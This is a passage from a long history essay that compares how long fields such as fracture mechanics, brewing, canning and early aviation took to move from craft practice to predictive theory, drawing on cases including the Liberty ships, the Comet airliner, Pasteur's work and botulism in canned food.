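Alan Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, wanted to know how much scratches weaken metal parts under repeated load. The best available mathematics implied that a scratch raises the stress at its tip two to six times, depending on its shape but not its size. So in a shaft one inch thick, a scratch a ten-thousandth of an inch deep should do as much harm as a groove a hundredth of an inch deep. Tests contradicted this, and most published results put the loss of strength below 20 per cent.

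*The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (Griffith, 1920) describes a test of whether the stress calculation was at fault. Griffith scratched a long, thin iron wire in a spiral, so that any yielding at the scratches would leave the wire twisted. The wire twisted permanently at a quarter to a third of the load that made the whole wire yield. This showed that the scratches did multiply the stress three or four times, so the mistake had to be in the assumption that a solid breaks wherever the stress passes a certain value.

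Griffith turned to energy instead. A stretched plate stores energy like a spring, and a crack releases some of it. Making a crack also costs energy, because it creates two new surfaces. For a plate one unit thick, with a crack of length 2a across the direction of pull:

energy released = π × stress² × a² ÷ E

energy spent on new surface = 4 × a × γ

E is the stiffness of the material and γ the energy needed to make one unit of surface area. The release grows with the square of the crack's length and the cost only in proportion to it, so beyond some length each further bit of cracking pays for itself. Setting the two rates of increase equal gives the stress at which this happens:

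breaking stress = √(2Eγ ÷ πa)

Griffith burst cracked glass tubes and bulbs under pressure and found that, as predicted, their strength was inversely proportional to the square root of the crack length, so a crack four times as long halved the strength. In a note at the end of the paper, he acknowledged that his version of the energy calculation needed a numerical correction. Cotterell puts the theoretical strength of ordinary glass at about 2,000 MPa and its measured strength at 170 MPa. Griffith attributed this gap to flaws about five thousandths of a millimetre in size.

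### Why designers ignored the formula

Erdogan (2000), in *Fracture mechanics*, says that engineers largely ignored this work until the early 1950s, and a calculation shows why. Steel has a stiffness of about 200,000 MPa and a surface energy of one or two joules per square metre. For a steel plate under a stress of 200 MPa, Griffith's formula predicts that a crack with a half-length of three to six thousandths of a millimetre will tear the plate apart. Shipbuilders could see that this was false, because ordinary steel plates carried such stresses with much worse scratches.

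The formula left out plastic deformation. Metal at the tip of a crack deforms before it breaks, and this absorbs far more energy than creating the new surface does. Orowan measured the depth of the deformed layer with X-rays in the 1940s. According to Cotterell, the energy absorbed by deformation in mild steel at temperatures near freezing is about two thousand times the surface energy. Using that figure in the formula raises the half-length at which a crack becomes dangerous to between 6 and 13 millimetres, which is believable. Plastic deformation also troubled theorists, because Griffith had assumed a material that stays elastic right up to the crack.

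Griffith's paper went unused for other reasons too. He had tested glass, and laboratory samples of metal were too small and too similar in size to show that large pieces break at lower stresses. He also wrote that scratches matter in ductile metals only under repeated loads. When a ship's plate cracked, the riveted seam usually stopped the crack at the plate's edge, so the damage led to repairs rather than disaster.

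### The Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American yards welded merchant ships, which was much faster than riveting them. A welded hull is in effect one piece of steel. The tanker *Schenectady* had just finished sea trials when it broke in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, on 16 January 1943. The night was still, and the air was at about −3°C. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker* reports that the average stress in the deck was only 68 MPa, and that the break began at a defective weld where the design already concentrated the stress.

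Published counts of the damage differ widely. Some cover only the Liberty ships, the standard wartime freighters, while others cover all welded merchant ships. Some count ships and others count incidents, and they stop at different dates. The US government's Board of Investigation had the best access, so its figures deserve the most weight. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) was written to defend the builder of the *Schenectady*, but it quotes several of the board's own figures.

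| Reported by | What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| TWI, from the board | Ships with fractures, out of 4,694 | 970 |
| Cushing, from the board | Ships with a complete fracture of the deck or bottom | 25 |
| Cushing, from the board | Ships in that group lost at sea | 8 |
| Cushing, from the board | Deaths from structural failure | 26 |
| Cotterell | Liberty ships lost or dangerously weakened | 145 |
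| Erdogan | Liberty ships and T2 tankers with brittle fractures | over 1,200 |

Erdogan also says that 233 of the ships he counts suffered catastrophic fractures and were lost to service. The board counted eight lost at sea, so both figures can be right only if most of the 233 were damaged but stayed afloat. By the board's count, about one ship in five cracked and very few people died.

The Coast Guard had repair yards send pieces of broken plate to the National Bureau of Standards. *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) reports on plates from 48 vessels, one of which had cracked a minute after launching. Most of the steel met its specification, but the specification covered chemical composition and strength in a slow pull. The ships had broken in the cold, mostly between 30 and 40°F (−1 to 4°C), from cracks that started at a notch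 such as a hatch corner, a ladder opening or a bad weld.

The bureau therefore used the Charpy test, in which a pendulum breaks a small notched bar and the height of its swing afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Repeating the test at different temperatures gives a transition temperature, below which the steel is brittle. Plates where a fracture had started were brittle at the temperature of the accident, and plates where one had stopped were generally less brittle.

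Repairs began before there was a theory of why the ships cracked. As early as May 1943 the bureau advised builders to replace sharp corners with curves and to weld more carefully, and in August it suggested barriers to stop a running crack. Yards riveted steel straps over slots cut in the hull, and by 1946 the board reported that the fractures were under control. Cotterell thinks steelmakers eventually solved the problem by producing steels with lower transition temperatures.

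These remedies had the usual limits of craft. The Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021) describes how the tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* broke in half in a storm in February 1952, although both had the four barriers that the rules required. The Charpy test had a similar weakness. By the early 1950s engineers considered a ship steel safe if it absorbed 20 joules in the test, a threshold based on the steels that had already broken. TWI explains that when steelmakers changed the alloy or the heat treatment, a steel could absorb more than 20 joules and still be unsafe.

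The board was also wrong, or at least claimed too much, when it concluded that the stresses left in metal as a weld cools did not contribute materially to the failures. Alan Wells, a British welding researcher, later built a machine that could pull welded plates a yard square. In results published from 1956, plates with a crack in the weld often broke at low loads, and some broke while cooling, under no external load. The cracks stopped at the edge of the zone that welding had left in tension.

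### The Comet and the stress intensity factor

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin to simulate flights. Erdogan reports that it had made 1,230 real flights and failed after 1,830 simulated ones, starting at the corner of a passenger window. The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,286 flights. According to Cotterell, its fast fracture started from a fatigue crack at a navigation window.

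De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue in 1953, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, and the section had survived more than ten times as many pressurisations as the Elba aircraft. But the company's engineers had first loaded it well above working pressure. This stretched the metal around the windows and left it in compression, which slowed cracking and made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aeroplanes themselves.

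George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, was by then turning Griffith's idea into something a designer could use. In 1948 he and Orowan had separately seen that the energy of plastic flow should replace the surface energy. Irwin then noticed that if the zone of flow is small compared with the crack, the rest of the body still behaves elastically, and the pattern of stress around the tip is the same for every crack. Only its intensity differs. In 1957 he published the general result. For a crack of half-length a in a wide plate under stress σ, the stress intensity factor is:

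K = σ√(πa)

The crack runs when K reaches a critical value, the material's toughness, which a laboratory can measure on a sample. Suppose a steel has a toughness of 30 MPa√m (the unit combines stress with the square root of length) and carries 200 MPa. Then:

a = (30 ÷ 200)² ÷ π = 0.0072 metres

A crack about 14 millimetres long (a half-length of 7 millimetres) will spread rapidly. At half the stress, a crack would have to be four times as long to do so.

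The formula roughly explains the *Schenectady* fracture. With the same toughness and a stress of 68 MPa, a crack would need a half-length of 62 millimetres to spread, and a crack 12 centimetres long is hard to miss. If welding had left 250 MPa of residual stress around the seam, a half-length of 5 millimetres would have been enough. These figures are only illustrative, because Irwin's method suits high-strength metals much better than ship steel, which deforms too easily around a crack except in severe cold.

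Knott (2015), in *Phenomena of rupture and flow in solids*, calls Irwin the father of fracture mechanics and Griffith its grandfather. *George Rankin Irwin*, a conference paper based partly on Irwin's private archive, describes his struggle to have the field recognised. As an undergraduate in the early 1950s, Cotterell learned five older theories of strength without any real explanation. One of the first uses of Irwin's method was to explain the Comet airliner's last fast fracture after it had happened.

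### Living with cracks

K tells a designer when a crack will run, but the Comet's cracks had grown for hundreds of flights before that. In the early 1960s Paul Paris found that the swing in K during each cycle of load governs this slow growth too. He and Erdogan set out the rule in 1963:

growth per cycle = C × (swing in K)ᵐ

For ordinary structural steels, m is about 3, and C is about 7 × 10⁻¹² when K is in MPa√m and growth is in metres per cycle. If the stress on the steel above goes from zero to 200 MPa and back in each cycle, a crack's half-length of 1 millimetre grows by about 10 nanometres per cycle at first. It reaches 7 millimetres, when the crack spreads suddenly, after about 130,000 cycles. The first millimetre of growth takes nearly half of those cycles.

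This made damage-tolerance rules possible. Until the 1960s, designers tried to ensure that no crack would start during a structure's life. Under these rules, they assume that cracks already exist and plan inspections to find them before the structure fails. In the example, a crack with a half-length of 2 millimetres is still almost 70,000 cycles from failure. If inspectors can reliably spot a crack that size, inspecting every 30,000 cycles gives them two chances to find it.

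In December 1969 an American F-111 fighter-bomber lost a wing after a manufacturing flaw had grown into a crack, and both crew members died. Schütz credits the accident with a complete change in the US Air Force's structural specifications. The Air Force began requiring damage tolerance in the 1970s, and the Federal Aviation Administration did the same for new airliners in 1978.

The method also had gaps. In 1988 an old Boeing 737 lost part of its roof over Hawaii because many small cracks had joined up, and a flight attendant died. Cotterell wrote in 2002 that engineers still understood this kind of cracking poorly.

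### Which accidents theory could have prevented

| Accident | Deaths | Relevant knowledge at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1842 | 52 to 200 | Mine-chain tests of 1837 | Research on axles |
| Newark, England, 1870 (axle) | 18 | Wöhler's tests, from 1860 | – |
| Penistone, England, 1884 (axle) | 24 | Wöhler's final report, 1870 | – |
| Welded ships, 1942–46 | 26 | Notched-bar tests; Griffith, 1920 | Transition temperatures; Irwin's work |
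| Two Comets, 1954 | 56 | Stress–life testing | Full-size fatigue tests |
| F-111, 1969 | 2 | Irwin, 1957; Paris, 1963 | Damage-tolerance rules |

Nobody could have calculated the life of the Versailles axle. By the time of the Newark and Penistone accidents, a railway could have sized its axles by Wöhler's method and retired them on schedule. This might not have prevented every accident, because his curves applied to sound metal and some axles had flaws from forging.

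The ships are the most awkward case. By Erdogan's account, engineers had known about notch brittleness since 1885, and the Charpy test was decades old. A buyer who had asked for that test at winter temperatures would have learned that the steel was brittle. But no one could have told him how much energy the steel needed to absorb, because investigators worked that out later from the broken ships. After another tanker split in December 1948, the official letter in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949) acknowledged that nobody had recognised notch sensitivity as important when the steel was bought. Griffith's formula would not have helped in 1942, because it left out the energy of plastic flow.

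Preventing the Comet failures did not require a new theory either. A fatigue test on a cabin that had not already been overloaded would probably have exposed the weakness. Only the F-111 failure came after a usable theory of cracks, and the Air Force had the equations but had not yet written them into its requirements.

### Two durations

Regular passenger railways, which put metal under millions of repeated loads, date from 1830. That makes 1830 a reasonable year from which to measure how long a predictive theory of metal failure took to develop, as 1860 is for a theory of metal structure.

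| What a practitioner could calculate | First use | Usable prediction | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hot to heat a steel before quenching | about 1860 | about 1900 | about 40 |
| How thick a bar will harden to its centre | about 1860 | 1942 | about 80 |
| The life of a sound axle | 1830 | 1860–70 | 30 to 40 |
| Whether a crack of known size will run | 1830 | 1957 | 127 |
| How long a crack takes to get there | 1830 | 1963 | 133 |

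Hardening a tool requires getting both the heat and the quench right, so a predictive theory of structure had to cover both, and the transition took about 80 years. The transition for failure took about 130 years, because the theory had to cover cracks, which were present in most of the axles, ships and aircraft whose failures killed people. The theory of structure came into routine use in the 1950s and the theory of cracks in the 1970s.

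If the count from failure to theory began with all-welded ships, around 1940, the wait for Irwin's formula would shrink to about 17 years. *A Critical Survey of Brittle Fracture in Carbon Plate Steel Structures*, which covers 64 failures on land going back to 1879, reports that cracks had crossed riveted joints and that there was no evidence that welding had made brittle failure more or less common. That weakens the case for the later start, which rests partly on the idea that rivets had kept cracks harmless. The shorter count would also leave out Griffith's 1920 paper, which supplied the energy argument Irwin needed.

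## Brewing and preserved food: from recipes to microbiology

The choice of starting date matters even more in brewing than in metals, because it changes the answer by nearly nine thousand years. *Applications of Wild Isolates of Saccharomyces Yeast for Industrial Fermentation* dates the oldest traces of fermented food, from Henan in China, to about 7000 BC. For most of the time since, people brewed at home or for their own taverns, where a sour batch was a small loss. The industrial brewery of the late eighteenth century is a better starting point, because brewers there began to measure what they were doing, and a single mistake could spoil a vast quantity of beer.

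### The thermometer and the saccharometer

London's five largest breweries produced an average of 50,000 barrels each in 1750 and 150,000 in 1799, according to *The Transformation of Brewing* (Anderson, 2005). Their main product was porter, a cheap, bitter brown beer.

A brewer first mashes malted grain in hot water to draw out its sugar. If the water is too cool, the beer comes out weak, and if it is too hot, the malt clots into a paste that traps the liquid. *Early heat determination in the brewery* (Sumner, 2005) describes how brewers judged the heat before they had thermometers. Many brought the water nearly to the boil and waited until the steam had cleared enough to see their faces in the surface. Others mixed boiling and cold water in fixed proportions. William Reddington, a commercial brewer whose book came out in 1760, used 22¼ barrels of boiling water and about 5⅜ of cold for his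 first mash of pale malt.

With cold water at 50°F (10°C), Reddington's mixture comes to about 180°F. If the cold water warms from 40°F in winter to 60°F in summer, the same recipe produces a mixture about 4°F hotter. Reddington knew results varied and told brewers to squeeze a handful of the malt before deciding how hot to make the next mash.

In 1758, Michael Combrune, who brewed ale just outside London, published the first known advice to brewers to use a thermometer. At one London distillery, which mashed grain much as brewers did, the first mash stayed between 136 and 138°F all year, according to records that begin in 1768.

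Combrune also had a theory, based on the chemistry of acids and oils. It gave the right heat for the mash:

average mashing heat = 2 × (maturation value − hop value) − malt-drying heat

This gives the brewer a number before he starts, as a predictive theory would. But Combrune took the values from his own tables of experience and patched the results with special corrections, and the chemistry behind them was wrong. Sumner shows that most later writers adopted the thermometer and ignored the theory.

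In the 1780s John Richardson of Hull introduced the saccharometer, a hydrometer for brewers, and 1785 is a reasonable date for its first use. Sugar makes the liquid denser, so the saccharometer floats higher when the mash has yielded more sugar. By 1800 many of the larger breweries had one.

In 1815 Joseph Gay-Lussac reported that 100 parts of sugar by weight give 51.34 parts of alcohol and 48.66 of carbon dioxide. The modern figures are almost the same, although in practice a little of the sugar turns into other things. A brewer who knew how much sugar he had could now calculate the most alcohol it would yield, decades before scientists agreed on what yeast was.

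A brewer could not predict whether a batch would go sour, and French winemakers had the same trouble. In 1803 the Institut de France offered a medal worth a kilogram of gold to anyone who could say what distinguishes a substance that causes fermentation from one that ferments, but nobody sent in a satisfactory answer.

### Was yeast alive?

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch microscope pioneer, described the round and oval globules of yeast in 1680. According to Buchner's Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation* (1907), other naturalists did not accept that the globules were plants, and people long regarded yeast as a kind of sediment.

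By the 1830s microscopes could show details about a thousandth of a millimetre across, several times smaller than a yeast cell. Three men then independently concluded that yeast is alive and causes fermentation. One of them, the Paris engineer Charles Cagniard-Latour, saw yeast globules grow out of other globules, and wrote in 1837 that yeast seems to break down sugar only while it is alive. Another, Friedrich Kützing, a German expert on algae, suggested that different organisms cause different fermentations, including the one that makes vinegar.

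Theodor Schwann, a physiologist in Berlin, did the most telling experiment. *Beginnings of microbiology and biochemistry*, by Barnett, describes how Schwann boiled yeast in sugar solution in four stoppered flasks and let them cool. He then let ordinary air into two flasks and air that had passed through a red-hot glass tube into the other two. Only the flasks with ordinary air fermented. The heated air still contained 19.4 per cent oxygen, so a lack of oxygen couldn't explain the difference. Schwann concluded that ordinary air contains something that starts fermentation and is destroyed by heat.

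The most powerful chemists of the day scorned the idea that yeast was alive. Jöns Berzelius said that it was no more an organism than a chemical precipitate was. Friedrich Wöhler and Justus von Liebig published an anonymous skit in which yeast under the microscope appeared as tiny animals, shaped like stills, that ate sugar and excreted alcohol. Liebig argued that yeast was decaying matter, and that the disturbance in its molecules spread to the sugar and broke it up.

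The chemists were hostile because they had just begun to show that they could do without a mysterious life force, and now biologists seemed to be bringing it back. In 1828 Wöhler had made urea, a substance found in urine, without a kidney or an animal. He and Liebig had also prepared an extract of bitter almonds that could break down a sugar compound with no living thing present. Barnett thinks the chemists' opposition probably delayed microbiology by about twenty years. That estimate may be a little high, since some scientists accepted in the 1840s that yeast was alive, but the next decisive experiments did come twenty years after Schwann's.

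### What Pasteur ruled out

Louis Pasteur, a chemist in Lille, began studying fermentation in the 1850s when a local distiller's beet-sugar fermentations kept failing. The distiller's son recalled that Pasteur saw round globules under the microscope when a batch was healthy and longer ones as it turned sour. Over the next twenty years, Pasteur ruled out the rival explanations of fermentation one by one.

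| Date | What Pasteur did | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1857 | Weighed the ingredients before and after, and found that yeast takes material from the sugar | Yeast as a catalyst that gives up nothing and takes nothing |
| 1860 | Found that about 5 per cent of the sugar becomes glycerol, succinic acid and other products | A simple split of sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide |
| 1860 | Grew yeast on sugar, an ammonium salt and phosphate | Decaying protein as the source of yeast |
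| 1861 | Showed that yeast can live with or without oxygen | Oxygen as a requirement for fermentation |
| Early 1860s | Kept boiled liquids clear in open flasks with long bent necks, which trapped dust | Air itself as the cause of growth and decay |
| 1876 | Published his book on beer, which traced spoilage to unwanted microbes | Souring as something beer does by itself |

A critic of Schwann's argument could say that the red-hot glass had spoiled the air in some way. The bent-necked flasks removed that objection because they let in fresh, unheated air.

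None of this showed how yeast breaks up sugar. Pasteur admitted in 1860 that he did not know, and that he could neither accept nor dismiss the idea that yeast makes a substance that breaks it up. He also wrongly thought that succinic acid, a by-product of fermentation, split cane sugar into simpler sugars. That same year, Marcellin Berthelot added far more succinic acid to a sugar solution than yeast would produce, and almost nothing happened. Filtered yeast extract did split the sugar, even in an alkaline solution, where acid could not have been responsible.

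Brewers also followed Pasteur's advice only partly. He devised a closed brewing system to keep bacteria out, but few breweries used it until the second half of the twentieth century. He thought heating was too harsh for beer, but German brewers were among the first to pasteurise it.

### One cell at Carlsberg

Wild yeasts can ruin a beer even when bacteria are kept out. Pasteur tried to purify yeast with tartaric acid, but *History and Domestication of Saccharomyces cerevisiae in Bread Baking* explains that this removed only the bacteria. Emil Christian Hansen, at the Carlsberg brewery's laboratory in Copenhagen, solved the problem by growing a stock of yeast from a single cell. In 1883 he introduced the method and the equipment for using it in a brewery.

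Anderson reports that within ten years, 173 breweries in 23 countries had Hansen's equipment, and laboratories in Copenhagen, Nuremberg and the United States supplied pure yeast to about 225 others. According to the history of baking yeast, few people accepted pure strains at first, because they doubted that the strains would stay pure and feared that the beer would taste worse. Anderson's figures show that many brewers soon got over these doubts, but pure cultures became common in Britain only in the 1960s. British brewers had a partial excuse, since a single strain could not produce their strong, long-stored stock ales, though it would have worked well for their ordinary beers.

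The best date for usable prediction is therefore 1883, about 98 years after first use. This date is generous, because Hansen's work helped brewers control fermentation more than calculate its results. A brewer who had tested a strain could expect his next clean batch to ferment like the last one, but he could not work out from theory how beer made with a new strain would taste.

### Something for Liebig

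In 1897 Eduard Buchner, a German chemist, supported part of Liebig's case by reporting that yeast juice could ferment sugar without any yeast cells. He ground yeast with quartz sand and a fine mineral powder until the cells burst, then wrapped the resulting dough in canvas and squeezed it in a hydraulic press, which gave about half a litre of juice per kilogram of yeast. When he added sugar, the juice frothed and produced alcohol and carbon dioxide in the same proportions as living yeast.

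Buchner argued that stray yeast cells in the juice could not explain the fermentation. Even ten times as many cells as the juice contained could not ferment a strong sugar solution. Toluene, which stops living yeast from fermenting, did not stop the juice from doing so. The juice still caused fermentation after he dried it to a powder and dissolved it again. The agent was a chemical, an enzyme he named zymase.

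In 1846 another German chemist had crushed yeast on ground glass, spending an hour on each gram, and saw no bubbles when he added sugar. People took this as proof that fermentation needs living cells. He may have worked too slowly, since Buchner found that the juice soon loses its ability to ferment sugar at room temperature.

In his lecture, Buchner refused to say that either the physiologists or the chemists had won. That is fair, although the physiologists had been right about the part that mattered to brewers. Liebig was right that a chemical process breaks down the sugar, but wrong to deny that living yeast makes the substance responsible. Buchner also said that scientists were still far from understanding how zymase worked, though brewers had by then been using pure cultures for over twenty years.

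### Sealed tins and the theory of bad air

Canned food followed a similar course, but people could die if the method failed. Nicolas Appert, a French food manufacturer, published his method in 1810. He sealed food tightly in containers and heated them in boiling water, which preserved the food, though he did not know why.

Gay-Lussac examined Appert's containers the same year. The air left in them had no oxygen, and the food began to ferment or rot only after he let air in, so he concluded that oxygen causes the decay. According to a 1939 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, early canners also blamed contact with air and based their practice on that belief. The mistake was partly useful, because a tin that keeps air out also keeps microbes out, but it led canners to focus on the seal rather than the temperature in the middle of the tin.

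The Royal Navy had canned meat on at least one ship by 1813 and was buying it in bulk by the late 1840s. In January 1852 *The Times* reported that inspectors at a naval yard near Portsmouth had found that most of the tins from one contractor, Stefan Goldner, were putrid. By the end of the inspection, they had reportedly condemned 5,468 of 6,378 tins. Newspapers suggested that Goldner's meat might have doomed Sir John Franklin's expedition, which had disappeared in the Arctic.

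Millar (2025), in *The Royal Navy's preserved meat "scandal"*, finds that bad science only partly explains the scandal. The contract forbade offal, so inspectors condemned any tin that contained it, even the sort of tongue that officers ate as a delicacy. Goldner's workers, unpaid and angry, had also put filth in some tins on purpose. Goldner's earlier meat was good. In 1926 a Liverpool professor opened a tin that searchers for Franklin had brought back from the Arctic and fed the contents to laboratory rats, which thrived.

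The ordinary rate of failure is better evidence that a theory was missing. About 5 per cent of all canned meat was condemned on ships, whoever had supplied it, because of rust, rough handling, bad seals or poor cooking. Some orders were much worse. Inspectors rejected 51,463 of the 86,543 pounds of meat that the firm of Cooper and Gamble delivered for one search expedition in 1850. Witnesses told Parliament that large tins were less reliable because it was hard to cook the meat at the centre, and one recommendation, a good rule of craft, was to buy nothing bigger than six pounds. But Sir Francis Baring, the minister responsible for the navy, still blamed air. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that no test could ensure that sound meat would stay sound if any air remained in the tin.

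The parliamentary committee heard of no illness from canned meat. Rotten tins smelled so foul that sailors threw them overboard at once.

### Clams and olives

By the 1890s canners knew about bacteria, but their food still spoiled unpredictably. MIT News' *Goldblith profiles mentor/colleague* reports losses of up to half of some packs. William Lyman Underwood, whose family firm canned clams, took the problem to Samuel Prescott, a young bacteriologist at MIT. They found bacteria that form spores, dormant cells with tough coats. According to IFT's *Two Happy Clams*, the spores could survive 24 hours in boiling water. Pressurized steam at about 120°C killed them in ten minutes.

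This explained why Appert's method sometimes failed. It also showed that a modest rise in temperature could do more than many extra hours of boiling. The two men went on to study canned corn, peas and spinach, but they did not give canners a way to calculate how long to heat a particular tin.

The most dangerous spores belong to *Clostridium botulinum*, a common soil bacterium. In a sealed container of low-acid food, the spores can grow and make a toxin that paralyses and often kills. The bacterium grows only without air, so an airtight seal helps it grow. The toxin has no smell or taste.

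In 1919 ripe olives from California caused a series of deaths in other states. The California Department of Public Health's *Significance & History of the Cannery Inspection Program* gives a total of 17, but its state figures add up to 19. The difference comes from the deaths near Detroit, which some sources compared in US Deadly Events' *1919 — Late Aug-Oct 18, Botulism, canned Cal. Olives* put at five and others at seven. Smithsonian Magazine counts 18 deaths in late 1919 and early 1920, including some in New York.

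The canning and olive industries paid for a commission of scientists, and in August 1920 California ordered packers to heat olives to a set temperature for a set time (240°F, or about 116°C, for at least 40 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine). Canned spinach then killed about 20 people in 1920–21. The state made rules for spinach too but had few inspectors, and by 1924 Californian olives had killed another eight people. The Cannery Inspection Act followed in 1925. As with boilers, the rules saved few lives until someone checked that people followed them.

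### How long to heat a tin

Heat does not kill all the spores in a tin at once. At a steady temperature it kills the same fraction of the survivors in each minute. The D-value, a term food scientists adopted later, is the number of minutes at a given temperature that kills 90 per cent of them:

survivors = starting number × 10^(−minutes ÷ D)

For botulism spores at 121°C, D is about 0.21 minutes, or 13 seconds. The standard safety rule for canned food that is low in acid calls for twelve such reductions, one after another:

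12 × 0.21 = 2.52 minutes

If every tin started with one spore, about one tin in a trillion would still contain a live spore after two and a half minutes at that temperature. The standard of twelve tenfold reductions goes back to experiments that Karl Meyer and J. R. Esty published in 1922, which used samples of up to 60 billion spores. Reducing 60 billion spores to fewer than one takes about eleven tenfold reductions, and the industry later settled on twelve.

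D falls about tenfold for every 10°C rise in temperature, so at 100°C it is around 26 minutes. Appert would have had to keep meat in boiling water for more than five hours to achieve twelve reductions and make it safe from botulism. At 240°F (116°C), twelve reductions take about nine minutes, so the Californian rule for olives left roughly half an hour for the heat to reach the middle of the container.

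Working out that delay was the other half of the problem. In 1920 W. D. Bigelow and his colleagues at the National Canners Association, the industry's trade body, published a method for doing it. They put a temperature probe at the slowest-heating point of a can and added up the killing effect of each minute. A minute at 111°C does a tenth as much as a minute at 121°C, and a minute at 101°C does a hundredth as much. Suppose the centre spends ten minutes at 101°C, ten at 111°C and two at 121°C:

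10 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 1 = 3.1 minutes at 121°C

This is more than 2.52, so the can is safe.

Bigelow's method needed a measured heating curve for each process. In 1923 Charles Olin Ball published formulas that let a canner calculate the time for a different steam temperature or can size. They relied on the regular way food heats up. In a can of solid food, after a short delay, the gap between the steam temperature and the temperature at the centre shrinks tenfold in a fixed number of minutes. If that number is 40, a centre 50°C cooler than the steam will be 5°C cooler after 40 minutes and half a degree cooler after 80. The number grows with the square of the can's width, so in a can of the same shape but twice as wide, each tenfold reduction takes 160 minutes. The navy's witnesses had noticed in 1852 that big tins were risky, and seventy years later a canner could calculate how much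 longer to heat them.

| | Brewing | Canning |
|---|---|---|
| First use | about 1785 | 1810 |
| Sound explanation | 1837 to 1860 | 1890s |
| Usable prediction | 1883 | 1920–23 |
| Transition time | about 98 years | 110 to 113 years |
| Routine use | 1890s in parts of Europe, 1960s in Britain | from 1925 in California |

The canning dates are firmer than the brewing ones because Ball's formulas fully meet the definition of a predictive theory. But the formulas applied only where someone controlled the heating. Botulism killed 851 people in the United States and Canada between 1899 and 1949, and the doctors who investigated one of the olive outbreaks noted that American cases had most often come from food canned at home.

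### Arsenic in the beer

By 1900 British brewers had good reason to consider themselves modern. According to Anderson, a writer who toured 111 breweries in the late 1880s found proper laboratories in 36 of them and at least a laboratory bench in 21 more. These benches usually held a microscope and some simple glassware.

In 1900, beer containing arsenic poisoned more than 6,000 people in the Midlands and north-west England, and more than 70 of them died. Since 1880 the tax rules had let brewers replace some of their malt with sugar, and one supplier had made its sugar with sulphuric acid contaminated with arsenic. For about four months, doctors blamed alcohol for the weak muscles and numb hands and feet they saw in heavy drinkers. Investigators later found that arsenic had also been getting into beer from other sources, and had probably been poisoning people for decades.

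Pasteur and Hansen had taught brewers to look for unwanted microbes. Sugar contaminated with arsenic still fermented, and a brewer who checked his yeast under a microscope might have found nothing wrong with it. Chemists had had a sensitive test for arsenic since 1836, but brewers did not routinely use it on their sugar.

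## Flight, undersea telegraphs, reactors and ciphers: cases that test the pattern

Every transition dated so far took at least half a century. Four more technologies meet the same conditions for inclusion, and leaving them out would wrongly suggest that theory always comes late. Undersea telegraphs and aeroplanes had a usable theory within about 15 years of first use, and nuclear reactors had one before they entered service. Ciphers are harder to place, because their designers have to predict what attackers will try next.

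### Flight

In October 1903 *The New York Times* guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a flying machine. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles, flew theirs that December. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, an essay on whether alignment is about to mature, uses the story to argue that a field can look hopeless until one missing thing is found. It suggests, half-jokingly, that flight had lacked a powerful enough engine.

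But the newspaper was commenting on an aeroplane with a 52-horsepower engine, while the Wrights' engine had about 12 horsepower. The aeroplane was Samuel Langley's, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, and it fell into the Potomac in October and again in December.

The Wrights had better measurements. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 had lifted much less than they expected from the standard formula:

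lift in pounds = k × wing area in square feet × (speed in miles per hour)² × lift coefficient

The coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the brothers had taken their values from Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer who died after a crash in 1896. Engineers used 0.005 for k, which measures the pressure of moving air, and credited the figure to John Smeaton, who had improved Newcomen's engine. The Wrights' glider trials pointed to about 0.0033. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long and tested up to 200 miniature wings in about two months, using a balance made of hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes.

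The 1903 aeroplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles per hour, with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the formula gives a lift of 0.0033 × 510 × 900 × 0.5, or 757 pounds, just enough to fly. A builder who used Smeaton's figure would have made the wings a third too small.

Like Durand and Lesley's later propeller tables, the Wrights' measurements predicted lift without explaining it. The Wrights also kept them private, so the measurements don't count as published theory.

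The explanation came from mathematicians. Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in 1906 showed that lift depends on how much faster the air flows over a wing than under it, but they treated the wing as endlessly long. Ludwig Prandtl, at Göttingen, published a theory of real wings in 1918. Air leaks around the tips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above and leaves a trail of whirling air behind. This tilts the lift slightly backwards, which slows the aeroplane. For the best-shaped wing:

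drag caused by lift = lift² ÷ (π × q × span²)

Here q is half the air's density times the speed squared. A monoplane that weighs about a tonne needs about 10,000 newtons of lift. At 40 metres per second, this drag is about 325 newtons with a 10-metre span and 226 newtons with a 12-metre span. A designer could now calculate how much drag longer wings would remove and compare that with their extra weight before building anything.

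The transition from craft to predictive theory took 9 years from 1909, when the US Army took a Wright aeroplane into service, or 15 years from the first flight. Hermann Glauert's 1926 textbook is a fair marker of routine use of the theory.

Most of the famous early accidents had other causes. Thomas Selfridge, an army lieutenant, died in 1908 when a propeller split and struck a wire that held the rudder. In 1912 the British army grounded its monoplanes after a run of fatal crashes, partly because it doubted the strength of their wings. By 1931 designers routinely used Prandtl's theory. That year a wooden wing broke off an airliner over Kansas after damp had weakened the glue, and all eight people aboard died.

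### The Atlantic cable

Telegraph companies laid the first successful undersea cable across the English Channel in 1851. Operators soon noticed that sharp signals came out of such cables late and spread out, so fast messages ran together. Michael Faraday identified the cause in 1853 (Hunt, 2004, *Lord Cable*). An insulated wire under water stores a lot of charge, and a steady current cannot flow until the battery has charged it.

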